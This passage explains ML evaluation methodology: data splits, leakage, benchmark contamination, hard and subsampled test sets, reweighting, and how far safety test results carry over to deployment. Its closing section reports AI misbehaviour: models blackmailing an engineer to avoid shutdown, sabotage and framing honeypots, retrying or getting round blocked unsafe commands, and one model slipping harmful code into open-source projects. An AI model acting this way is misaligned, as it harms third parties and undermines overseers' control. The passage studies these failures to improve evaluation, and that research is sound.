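A forward-in-time split trains on everything before a cutoff date and tests on what came later. If the model will stay in use for a year without retraining, leaving a gap between the training and test periods gives a better idea of its error late in that year. Hornung and colleagues simulated data that drifted steadily over ten seasons, with the first eight available for training. Random cross-validation mostly underestimated the error. Training on seven seasons and testing on the eighth gave a noisier estimate, but it was mostly unbiased for the period immediately afterwards. After that, the true error tended to rise quickly.

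Averaging over successive forward splits (train on season one and test on season two, then train on both and test on season three, and so on) also tended to understate the error when drift was strong, because the early models were tested with more recent training data. The data for a model trained on season one is one season old in season two, while the data for a model trained on all eight seasons is on average 4.5 seasons old in season nine. With little or no drift, the average was too high instead, because the early models had so little training data.

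Grouping makes the estimate noisier. In the activity study, the reported spread of F1 was 0.034 under grouped folds and 0.012 under random ones.

### Checks for leakage

An evaluator can look for leakage in a split that already exists:

- Search for identifiers and exact duplicates that appear on both sides. This takes minutes, but it misses paraphrases and repeated measurements.
- Find each held-out sample's most similar training sample, and compare the error on samples with close neighbours to the error on the others. In the opening example, this would give 2% and 20%. Some of the difference may arise because common kinds of sample are both easier and more likely to have neighbours.
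- Score the same model under random and grouped folds. A large gap means that the families matter, though not necessarily that the grouped figure is the right one for deployment.
- Train a classifier to predict the source of each sample, as Fomin did. If it fails, source-specific shortcuts are unlikely to be a serious problem.

These checks are also worth running after a similarity-based split. In the peptide study, a split made with a standard sequence-clustering tool still put some pairs of sequences on opposite sides even though they were more similar than the intended threshold.

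### Choosing settings for an unfamiliar source

A developer who expects new sources in deployment also has to decide which data to use to validate the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three options and introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test, the researchers treated one domain as the target and trained on the others.

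The first method validates on held-out images from the training domains, which makes sense if the target resembles them. The second leaves out one training domain at a time for validation. This assumes that all the domains, including the target, are drawn from a wider population of domains. The third validates on labelled images from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it only to see how much better the choice of model could be, since a developer facing a new domain has no such images.

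The table gives the average accuracy on the target for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training samples.

| Settings chosen on | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| A left-out domain | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| The target | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Validating on a left-out domain did worse than validating on familiar ones, but most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. This is an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. It has only three domains, so after the developer sets aside the target and a validation domain, only one is left for training. On the other six datasets, the difference is 0.8 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not conclude that validating on familiar domains is the right method, and the results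 for the target suggest room for improvement.

Later work has not settled the question. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used two image benchmarks to design a rule for choosing settings, then tested it unchanged on two others. The rule took the 16 of 64 settings that did best on familiar domains, then picked the one with the best results on left-out domains after a penalty for variation between them. Over 14 new targets, it beat plain validation on familiar domains by an average of 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0). It did better on five targets, by up to 2.7 points, and worse on nine, by up to 4.3. The interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equally good.

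Validation on altered data has produced much larger gains. A developer with only one source can't leave a source out, so *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) validated on artificially altered images instead. Choosing a model this way, rather than with an ordinary validation set, raised accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS, a DomainBed dataset, and by 7.3 on another benchmark. The study chose between training methods as well as settings, so a good choice may have mattered more than in Zaveri's experiments.

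Some researchers prefer to validate models on data from the target domain. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that models with equal accuracy on familiar domains can behave very differently on new ones, and that labelling a few target samples is often feasible. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition, mainly validates on familiar domains, as most studies in its field do, and warns that using target data to choose a model leaks information from the test.

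When data is available from several sources but not from the target, validating on held-out data from the training sources is a reasonable way to choose settings, but not to estimate the error on a new source.

### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Developers of large language models rarely make a clean split between training and test data. Much of the training text comes from the public internet, and so do many benchmarks. If the test questions or their answers get into the training data, researchers call the benchmark contaminated.

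SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found one fault in what models had seen during training and another in the tests.

OpenAI looked for exposure in training by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). GPT-5 had the problem, the original human fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. For problems that seemed strongly contaminated, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count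 of exposed tasks, so nobody can correct the scores as in the 12.8% example.

The faulty tests, by contrast, can reject a correct fix from a model that has never seen the benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded particular details, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and another 5.1% had other flaws. Because OpenAI reviewed only problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of its 500. A model without exposure that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

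Exposure lowers the measured error and faulty tests raise it, but the two effects don't simply cancel, because a model that has seen the original fix may reproduce the exact name that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On such tasks, a higher score may reflect more exposure rather than better programming.

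OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Privately written tasks reduce the risk that the model saw the test tasks in training. Another option is a forward-in-time split, which uses only tasks written after the model's training data ends. Much higher error on these tasks than on older ones is a sign of contamination, unless the newer tasks are harder.

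### Matching the split to the way new cases arrive

Grouped splits can also overstate the error. A spam filter for one company will mostly receive mail from senders already in its training data, so testing it only on new senders is harder than actual use. Hornung and colleagues say that ordinary cross-validation is the right choice when new cases will come from clusters already in the dataset. Wide buffers between training and test locations can likewise overstate the error of a mapping model that only has to fill gaps between evenly spread measurements, because the test requires extrapolation that the model won't need in use.

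The opening example shows how large either mistake can be. Let $h$ be the share of held-out items with relatives in training, and $d$ the share of deployment cases with relatives there. If the model's error is $e_{\text{fam}}$ on familiar families and $e_{\text{new}}$ on new ones, then

$$\text{measured error}-\text{deployment error}=(d-h)(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{fam}}).$$

In the example, the random split has $h=0.4$ and a grouped split has $h=0$. If 10% of deployment cases have relatives in training ($d=0.1$), the deployment error is 18.2%, so the random split's 12.8% is 5.4 points too low and the grouped split's 20% is 1.8 points too high. If 30% have relatives ($d=0.3$), the deployment error is 14.6%, and the grouped split is further off than the random split, at 5.4 points too high. Unless the model does equally well on both kinds of case, the measured error is right only when $h=d$,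 so the split should match the way new cases will arrive.

| New cases in deployment | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| More samples from the same people, with little change over time | Random |
| Places between existing measurements | Random, if the measurements are evenly spread |
| New people | Folds grouped by person |
| A new hospital or type of data | Leave one source out |
| Next month's traffic | Train on the past, test on the latest period |

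The test in the last row usually has about the right mix, because recent traffic contains familiar and new families in roughly the same proportions as next month's traffic will. It doesn't show the effect of a sudden change, such as attackers adapting to a new filter. Leaving out a dataset doesn't show that either, and Fomin adds that the result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets differ from real traffic. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix can report the two errors separately, here 2% on familiar families and 20% on new ones, so that each user can calculate the average for their own traffic.

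## Test items chosen for difficulty or cost

Developers often choose test items for their difficulty or to save money, regardless of how common the items are in use. They may collect items that earlier models got wrong, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare good models. Or they may cut a benchmark from many thousands of items to a hundred because running all of it costs too much. Both choices can make the measured error very different from the deployment error, and correcting for them requires a record of how the items were chosen.

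### Selecting on past failure

Suppose experts write 10,000 questions and model A gets 20% of them wrong. The experts keep those 2,000 questions as a hard test set, so A's measured error on it is 100%. Model B also gets 20% of the original questions wrong, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with A's, so it gets 60% of the hard set wrong. Anyone who saw only the hard set results would conclude that B is much better than A, although the two models are equally good on the original questions.

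More generally, if A and B err on shares $e_A$ and $e_B$ of the original questions and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, then B's error on the questions that A failed is

$$e_B+\rho\sqrt{\frac{e_B(1-e_B)(1-e_A)}{e_A}}.$$

The hard set therefore penalises models that make similar mistakes to A. Model C gets 30% of the original questions wrong, but its mistakes have a correlation of only 0.1 with A's. It gets 39% of the hard set wrong and ranks above B there, even though B does better on the original questions.

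If A's answers vary from run to run, even A will seem to improve when it retakes the test. Suppose it always fails on 10% of the original questions, fails half the time on another 20%, and never fails on the rest. In a single run it gets 20% wrong, and half of those failures come from the second group. If those failures become the hard set, A fails on only 75% of them in a second run. This is selection optimism in reverse, because some questions entered the test through A's bad luck.

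### How a new ImageNet test became harder

A noisy filter can unintentionally make a test harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers had used for almost a decade. They wanted to know whether years of tuning had overfitted models to the old test set.

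Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of the original test set, and asked paid annotators which ones matched their labels. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who accept it, and images with a high selection frequency also tend to be easier for models. For each class, the researchers picked ten images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution in the original test set.

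Accuracy on the new images still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling noise could explain only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas overfitting to the old test should have hurt them most, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

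Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to noise in the selection frequencies, since only about ten annotators had judged each image. The Flickr pool contained many poor images of the kind that ImageNet's creators had removed. A Flickr image accepted by eight of ten annotators was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same votes to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance, so matching the two sets on votes left the new set with worse images.

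In their simplest illustration, with $n$ annotators per image, a share $n/(n+4)$ of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. That share is 71% with 10 annotators and 91% with 40. Adding annotators reduces the bias but never removes it entirely.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier votes the new set had been two points higher. After correcting for this bias, they estimated an accuracy drop of 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) instead of 11.7. An evaluator who filters items by a noisy measure of difficulty should remeasure the difficulty of the chosen items before reporting it.

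### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 academic questions chosen to be hard for leading language models, which already scored over 90% on MMLU, an older test of broad academic knowledge. The organisers tried every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions the models couldn't answer. Expert reviewers narrowed these down to the final exam.

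A second filter targeted questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search tools. People then checked each one and removed any that were easy to look up.

At launch the best score was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1. Together, the screening models had correctly answered roughly 80% of the submitted questions, so the low scores reflect the filter as well as the difficulty of expert questions. Neither figure measures a single model's accuracy on ordinary expert questions, because contributors were trying to stump the models and several models had a chance to answer each question.

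Scores this low are also hard to compare. In the preview version, 24% of the questions were multiple-choice. If each had five options, guessing on them would score nearly 5% overall. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* warned that small differences in accuracy did not distinguish models whose confidence intervals overlapped.

By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the highest score, 48.4%, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields. Some of that 40-point rise occurred because the screening had lowered the starting score. An evaluator could measure how much by giving the old and new models fresh expert questions that had not been screened using any model.

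In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks language models, replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

The same update dropped "saturated" questions from another test in the index. Removing questions that every model gets right distorts comparisons less than choosing questions because one particular model failed them. If a quarter of the questions are removed this way, one model's error might rise from 30% to 40% and another's from 15% to 20%, so their order stays the same. But if a later model would fail one of the removed questions, the shortened test won't show it.

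### Threats that a production filter missed

Safety teams often build tests from failures in live use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026 to block harmful prompts and replies. Over the next three months, a monitoring system and Sangfor's security staff identified threats that were getting past it. The researchers built test sets, mostly from real traffic, for six of these threats, including gambling advice and harmful requests disguised as classical Chinese. Each set contains both harmful and harmless cases.

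The table averages the F1 scores that Ming and colleagues report, on a scale where a perfect filter scores 100.

| Filter | Six missed threats | Six public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, March 2026 | 58.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 66.2 | 85.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 72.9 | 88.4 |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 97.9 | 86.8 |

Sangfor's original filter and Qwen3Guard-8B did about equally well on the public benchmarks, but Sangfor's was eight points behind on the threats, which were in the test because Sangfor's filter had let them through. That selection rule could account for the gap. Qwen3Guard-8B is also a larger model with different training, however, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the selection rule alone.

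Six rounds of retraining, each aimed at one of these threats, raised the average by about 40 points on the missed threats and by 1.5 on the public benchmarks. This is good evidence that Sangfor closed the particular gaps it had found, although the company was testing its own product. We can't tell from either gain how much the failure rate fell on customers' traffic, because that depends on how common each threat is. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, another safety test that concentrates on difficult cases, has the same problem.

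### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Evaluators who want to save money look for a small subset that gives nearly the same score as the full benchmark. The simplest choice is a random subset. Other methods use earlier models' results to choose questions that seem to represent many others. If each earlier model nearly always got a group of 20 questions all right or all wrong, one of those questions can stand in for all 20. This works only as long as new models' results on the 20 questions also match each other.

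*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 70 benchmarks. For the 44 text benchmarks, the table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the full score and the score estimated from 2%, 10% or 50% of the questions.

| Method | 2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
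| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 |

Random subsets were about as accurate as TinyBenchmarks with 2% of the questions and more accurate with 50%. Anchor Points barely improved with more questions, which suggests a bias that a larger subset doesn't remove. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, Anchor Points had a lower error than random selection at 2% (12.35 points against 13.32) but a much higher error at 50% (5.34 against 1.82).

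The weakness of random selection is an occasional subset that is too easy or too hard for every model at once. If $k$ questions come from a benchmark of $N$, and $M$ models have scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ across questions and average correlation $\rho$, this shared shift has standard deviation

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

If many models each get 80% of 1,000 questions right ($\sigma=0.4$), with a correlation of 0.6 between models, then testing them on a random draw of 100 of those questions shifts all their scores by a shared amount with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The shared shift exceeds 5.8 points in one draw out of 20. Testing more models doesn't average it away, but it cancels out when comparing models tested on the same subset.

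Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few "probe" models that are cheap to run score closest to their average on a larger pool. If the probes explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in question difficulty, a perfect match cuts the shared shift to $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ of its former size, so an $R^2$ of 75% would halve it. The match would help much less if the questions that are difficult for the probes differ from those that are difficult for the models under test. Even so, Ling and colleagues report that BestRand's errors were on average 21.8% lower than those of competing methods when the new models came from other families, score ranges or periods.

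Two other studies tested subsets on models or tasks that had not been used to choose them. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used 12 models to choose questions with each method, then measured how well six other models' scores on the subsets correlated with their full scores. Averaged over subset sizes, the correlation was 0.891 for random selection and 0.892 for a method based on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question. Another method that learned from the first 12 models reached only 0.854, possibly because it overfitted to them.

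*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose five whole benchmarks, rather than individual questions, to predict scores on a kind of benchmark left out of the selection. On a collection of text-embedding tests, the five chosen benchmarks explained those scores no better than five random ones did (a difference in $R^2$ of −0.009, interval −0.040 to 0.023). On a second collection the difference was also near zero, but the interval ran from −0.180 to 0.182, so a large advantage either way remains possible. The study recommends adding scores on the new kind of benchmark to the selection process as soon as some models have them.

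Deliberate selection can still work better than random selection when the goal is to rank models. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) picked time-series datasets with a farthest-first rule like Kennard-Stone's. These subsets preserved the ranking of methods better than random subsets when the distances between datasets were meaningful. As with Kennard-Stone splits, the average error on such a subset may be misleading even when the ranking is right.

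### Reweighting a test to match deployment

If an evaluator knows how much each kind of input is overrepresented, reweighting can correct the average. For $m$ test items with losses $L_i$, the reweighted error is

$$\hat R_w=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_iL_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{share of item } i\text{'s kind in deployment}}{\text{share of that kind in the test set}}.$$

Suppose risky prompts are 1% of a chatbot's traffic and it fails on 5% of them. It fails on 0.01% of the rest. The deployment error is

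$$0.01\times5\%+0.99\times0.01\%\approx0.06\%.$$

A test set that is half risky prompts has an expected error of $(5\%+0.01\%)/2\approx2.5\%$, about 42 times too high. To correct it, the evaluator gives each risky prompt a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$ and each ordinary prompt a weight of $0.99/0.5=1.98$. The expected result is

$$0.5\times0.02\times5\%+0.5\times1.98\times0.01\%\approx0.06\%.$$

The evaluator has to know the true share of each kind of prompt in traffic. If risky prompts are 2% of traffic, the deployment error is 0.11%, but the weights above still give 0.06%. If the evaluator samples items from a traffic log and knows each item's probability of being selected, they can weight the items in inverse proportion to those probabilities without sorting them into kinds.

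The test items of each kind must also be typical of that kind in deployment, because reweighting by kind doesn't show whether they are. If the risky prompts came from a list of past failures, the chatbot might fail on 20% of them instead of 5%, and the reweighted error would be 0.21%.

Every kind of input also needs some chance of entering the test. A test made up only of risky prompts cannot measure error on the other 99% of traffic, however its results are weighted. A hard set built from the questions that model A failed has the same problem, because it excludes every question A answered correctly. Keeping a random sample of the rejected questions fixes this. In the opening example, model B fails on 60% of the questions that A failed and 10% of the others. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the original questions, 0.2 and 0.8, gives B's error on the full set, 20%.

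### How large weights raise the variance

A reweighted estimate can depend heavily on a few items. For example, a test might have 10,000 prompts, half of them risky and half ordinary. If the chatbot is expected to fail on 250 risky prompts, those failures together add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. It is expected to fail on an average of only 0.5 ordinary prompts, but each of those failures would add almost 0.02 points. The ordinary prompts therefore account for 95% of the estimate's variance.

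The standard error of the reweighted estimate is 0.014 points, compared with 0.024 for 10,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic. Oversampling risky prompts therefore helped, and a random sample would need about 29,000 prompts to do as well. Oversampling them further soon makes things worse:

| Risky share of the test | Weight of an ordinary prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (random traffic) | 1 | 0.024 points |
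| 18% (best for this example) | 1.2 | 0.012 points |
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.014 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.099 points |

In the last row, only 100 of the prompts are ordinary. The chatbot will probably pass all of them, giving an estimate of about 0.05%. About one time in 100, it will fail one of them, which will raise the estimate by almost one percentage point.

The error bar calculated from the data can fail to reflect this risk. Even when half the test prompts are ordinary, there is a 61% chance that the chatbot passes all 5,000 of them. The usual formula then treats the ordinary failure rate as exactly zero and gives a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points. If the measured risky failure rate is 5%, the 95% interval runs from 0.044% to 0.056%, which excludes the true rate of 0.06%. When a heavily weighted group has few or no failures, the evaluator needs a method designed for rare failures.

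### Active testing

Sometimes inputs are plentiful but judging the outputs is expensive, for instance when a doctor has to read every reply. Active testing, introduced in *Active Testing* (2021), chooses which items to label, favouring those expected to tell the evaluator most about the error, and then corrects for that choice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. The procedure is:

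1. Collect a pool of $N$ unlabelled inputs from the population of interest.
2. Give each remaining input a positive score, for example based on how likely a cheap model thinks a failure is.
3. Draw one input with probability $q$ proportional to its score, label the output, and record the loss.
4. Update the scores if the new label is informative, and repeat until there are $M$ labels.
5. Average the losses with weights that offset the unequal probabilities.

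A plain average in the last step would be biased towards the kinds of item that the scores favour. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, known as LURE, instead gives the $m$-th labelled item the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator drew it at that step. If all remaining items are equally likely, every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to $1/(Nq_m)$.

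Suppose a cheap model flags 10% of a pool of 100,000 replies, and 40% of the flagged replies and 1% of the others are failures. The error over the pool is then 4.9%. If the evaluator can afford 100 labels and selects replies at random, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the evaluator instead selects replies in proportion to the square root of their failure probability, about 41% of the labels go to flagged replies. The unweighted error would then average about 17%, but weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability brings the average back to 4.9%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Random selection would need about 220 labels to reach the same precision.

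A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate, so the gain depends on the quality of the scores. If the scoring model assigns a very low chance of error to some type of failure, those items get tiny sampling probabilities and therefore huge weights. An evaluator can limit this by making one draw in five uniformly at random, which keeps the weights at or below about 5 in a large pool. The weights correct only for how items are drawn from the pool, so they don't remove distribution shift.

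A subset chosen by a fixed rule usually can't be corrected this way, because the items it leaves out had no chance of selection.

### What hard test sets are good for

Hard items are an efficient way to compare strong models. Suppose two models get 1% and 2% of all questions wrong, and all their mistakes fall within the hardest 5%. On 1,000 random questions, the expected difference is one point and its standard error is about 0.54 points if the models' mistakes are independent, so the comparison may well be inconclusive. On 1,000 of the hard questions, the expected error rates are 20% and 40%, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of two. The comparison is fair only if neither model, nor one closely related to either, was used to choose the questions.

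Hard sets are also useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old problem. Sangfor tests each new version of its filter on the threats from earlier rounds. It releases the version only if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any old one. Each threat's share of traffic doesn't matter here, because Sangfor is checking whether a known weakness has returned.

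## Whether safety test sets resemble deployment

Developers use safety test sets to measure how often a model behaves harmfully or against its instructions. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Developers usually look for test prompts that are likely to cause trouble rather than sampling conversations at random, so a 1% failure rate on the test set does not mean that the model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100.

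### Where the prompts come from

Safety prompts have five common sources. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a model released in September 2026.

- Experts: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote simulated hacking challenges for Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking open-source software.
- Other models: OpenAI instructed "attacker" models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and aimed them at earlier GPT models.
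- Published benchmarks: OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and added a forbidden shortcut to each.
- User traffic: a test of factual accuracy uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error.
- Safety-training data: a developer with 10,000 prompts for safety training can keep 1,000 of them for testing.

Prompts from real users may not be representative of ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's accuracy test included only conversations in which a user had noticed and reported a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI therefore expects error rates to be much higher on this test than in ordinary use.

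### Held-out safety-training data

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 harmful requests from 50 templates, trains a chatbot to refuse 9,000 of them, and tests it on the other 1,000. The test requests are new, but the chatbot has already seen many requests built from each template. A low failure rate shows that it learned to refuse these 50 kinds of requests. The test doesn't cover other kinds of requests, or situations where the danger lies in the chatbot's actions rather than in the user's request.

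Like other random splits of related samples, a random split of harmful requests tests a chatbot only on kinds of request that are also in its training data. If the chatbot fails on 0.1% of these familiar requests and 5% of unfamiliar ones, and 10% of the harmful requests it receives in deployment are unfamiliar, its error on harmful requests in deployment is 0.59%, almost six times the measured 0.1%.

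Holding out a whole source of prompts is a better test. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. A single failure rate for the whole set can hide a weakness against this unfamiliar attacker. If the overall rate is 1%, the rate on the unfamiliar half could be as high as 2%. The two attackers may also share techniques, in which case the unfamiliar half would partly resemble the training data.

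Another safeguard is to build the test after training has finished. OpenAI did this for a test of how a model responds when a second model blocks one of its commands as unsafe. The tested model fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never failed. In a related test, where the obstacle was an access error or a similar warning, Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

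Astra can't have memorised these tests, because OpenAI wrote them after training. But it may still have trained on similar situations, since OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Outsiders can't tell how closely those tasks resembled the tests.

### Training on prompts like the test's

The best recent evidence on whether safety training carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 the company found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tasks were agentic, meaning that the models could act through tools such as e-mail as well as answer questions.

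Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the failures of the Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been good enough when people mostly used models for chat, but it did not prepare the Claude 4 models for agentic work. A test set held out from the same data would also have contained almost no tool use, so good results on it would not have revealed the problem.

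Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They tested it on three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
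|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, where the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on the honeypot test, but their results differed on other tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice chats had the best overall result on an older version of that audit. A developer who tracked only the honeypot results could not have told the two models apart, because training on similar prompts had made the honeypot test less useful for detecting problems.

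Anthropic used honeypot-like scenarios to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

The advice chats contained no tools and no dilemma for the AI itself, so a chat format can't be the whole reason the earlier training failed. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues think explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. Their honeypot results support this, because responses with better reasoning cut misbehaviour much further with a similar amount of data.

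Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets on the honeypots, which makes the honeypots a validation set. The 1% may therefore be somewhat optimistic. The audit is more independent, but it also uses simulated scenarios, so it can't show how often the models would misbehave in deployment.

### Zero failures on one kind of input

A model with no failures on a test can still fail often in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states more generally that zero failures on prompts from one population place no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless some assumption links the two.

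To see why, divide all inputs into two regions, chat requests and agentic tasks, and suppose that a model never fails on the first and always fails on the second. If agentic tasks are a share $a$ of the population behind the test and a share $b$ of deployment, the two error rates are

$$R_P=a,\qquad R_Q=b.$$

A model's failure rate on test prompts, $a$, can be very different from its failure rate in deployment, $b$. If $a$ is 0.01% and $b$ is 30%, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. If the test excludes agentic tasks, even a million prompts won't reveal failures that occur only in those tasks.

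Few models are so extreme, but Astra's results show a milder version of the pattern. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, the shortcut was to attack a service outside the assigned task, and Astra never tried it. That result did not predict how Astra would behave in AISI's challenges, which also involved difficult hacking problems, but where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. AISI simulated everything, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it might behave differently with real targets.

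A useful limit on deployment error needs an assumption about the inputs that the test lacks. Suppose these make up a share $u$ of deployment, the model fails on a share $r$ of the rest, and its failure rate on the missing kinds is at most $c$ times as high. Then

$$R_Q\le(1-u)\,r+u\,c\,r.$$

With $r=0.3\%$, $u=30\%$ and $c=10$, deployment error is at most 1.1%. Without an assumption about $c$, the limit is just over 30%, because the model might fail on every input of a missing kind.

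Evaluators can estimate $u$ by sorting a random sample of traffic into kinds. A value for $c$ is harder to justify. Evaluators can estimate it roughly by holding out whole kinds of prompt from training, and it can be large. Fomin's filters raised false alarms on office e-mails about 22 times as often when they had seen no such e-mails in training. However, this method only covers kinds of prompt that someone thought to collect.

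Some kinds of input may be more common in deployment than in the test. Deployment error is at most $w$ times the test population's error if no kind of input is missing from that population, none is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as it is there, and the model fails equally often on the test's examples of each kind and on those in deployment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that some misbehaviour may arise only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

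A high failure rate on a test doesn't imply a high failure rate in deployment. But even one failure shows that the model can fail in that way, and a developer may need to know this however rare the situation is.

### Comparing benchmarks with user queries

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, also measured how much AdvBench and HarmBench, two public benchmarks of harmful requests, differ from ordinary use. For comparison, Kaur took 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

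Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One compares the words in the prompts and gives rarer words more weight. The other compares lists of numbers produced by a neural network, which gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the user queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

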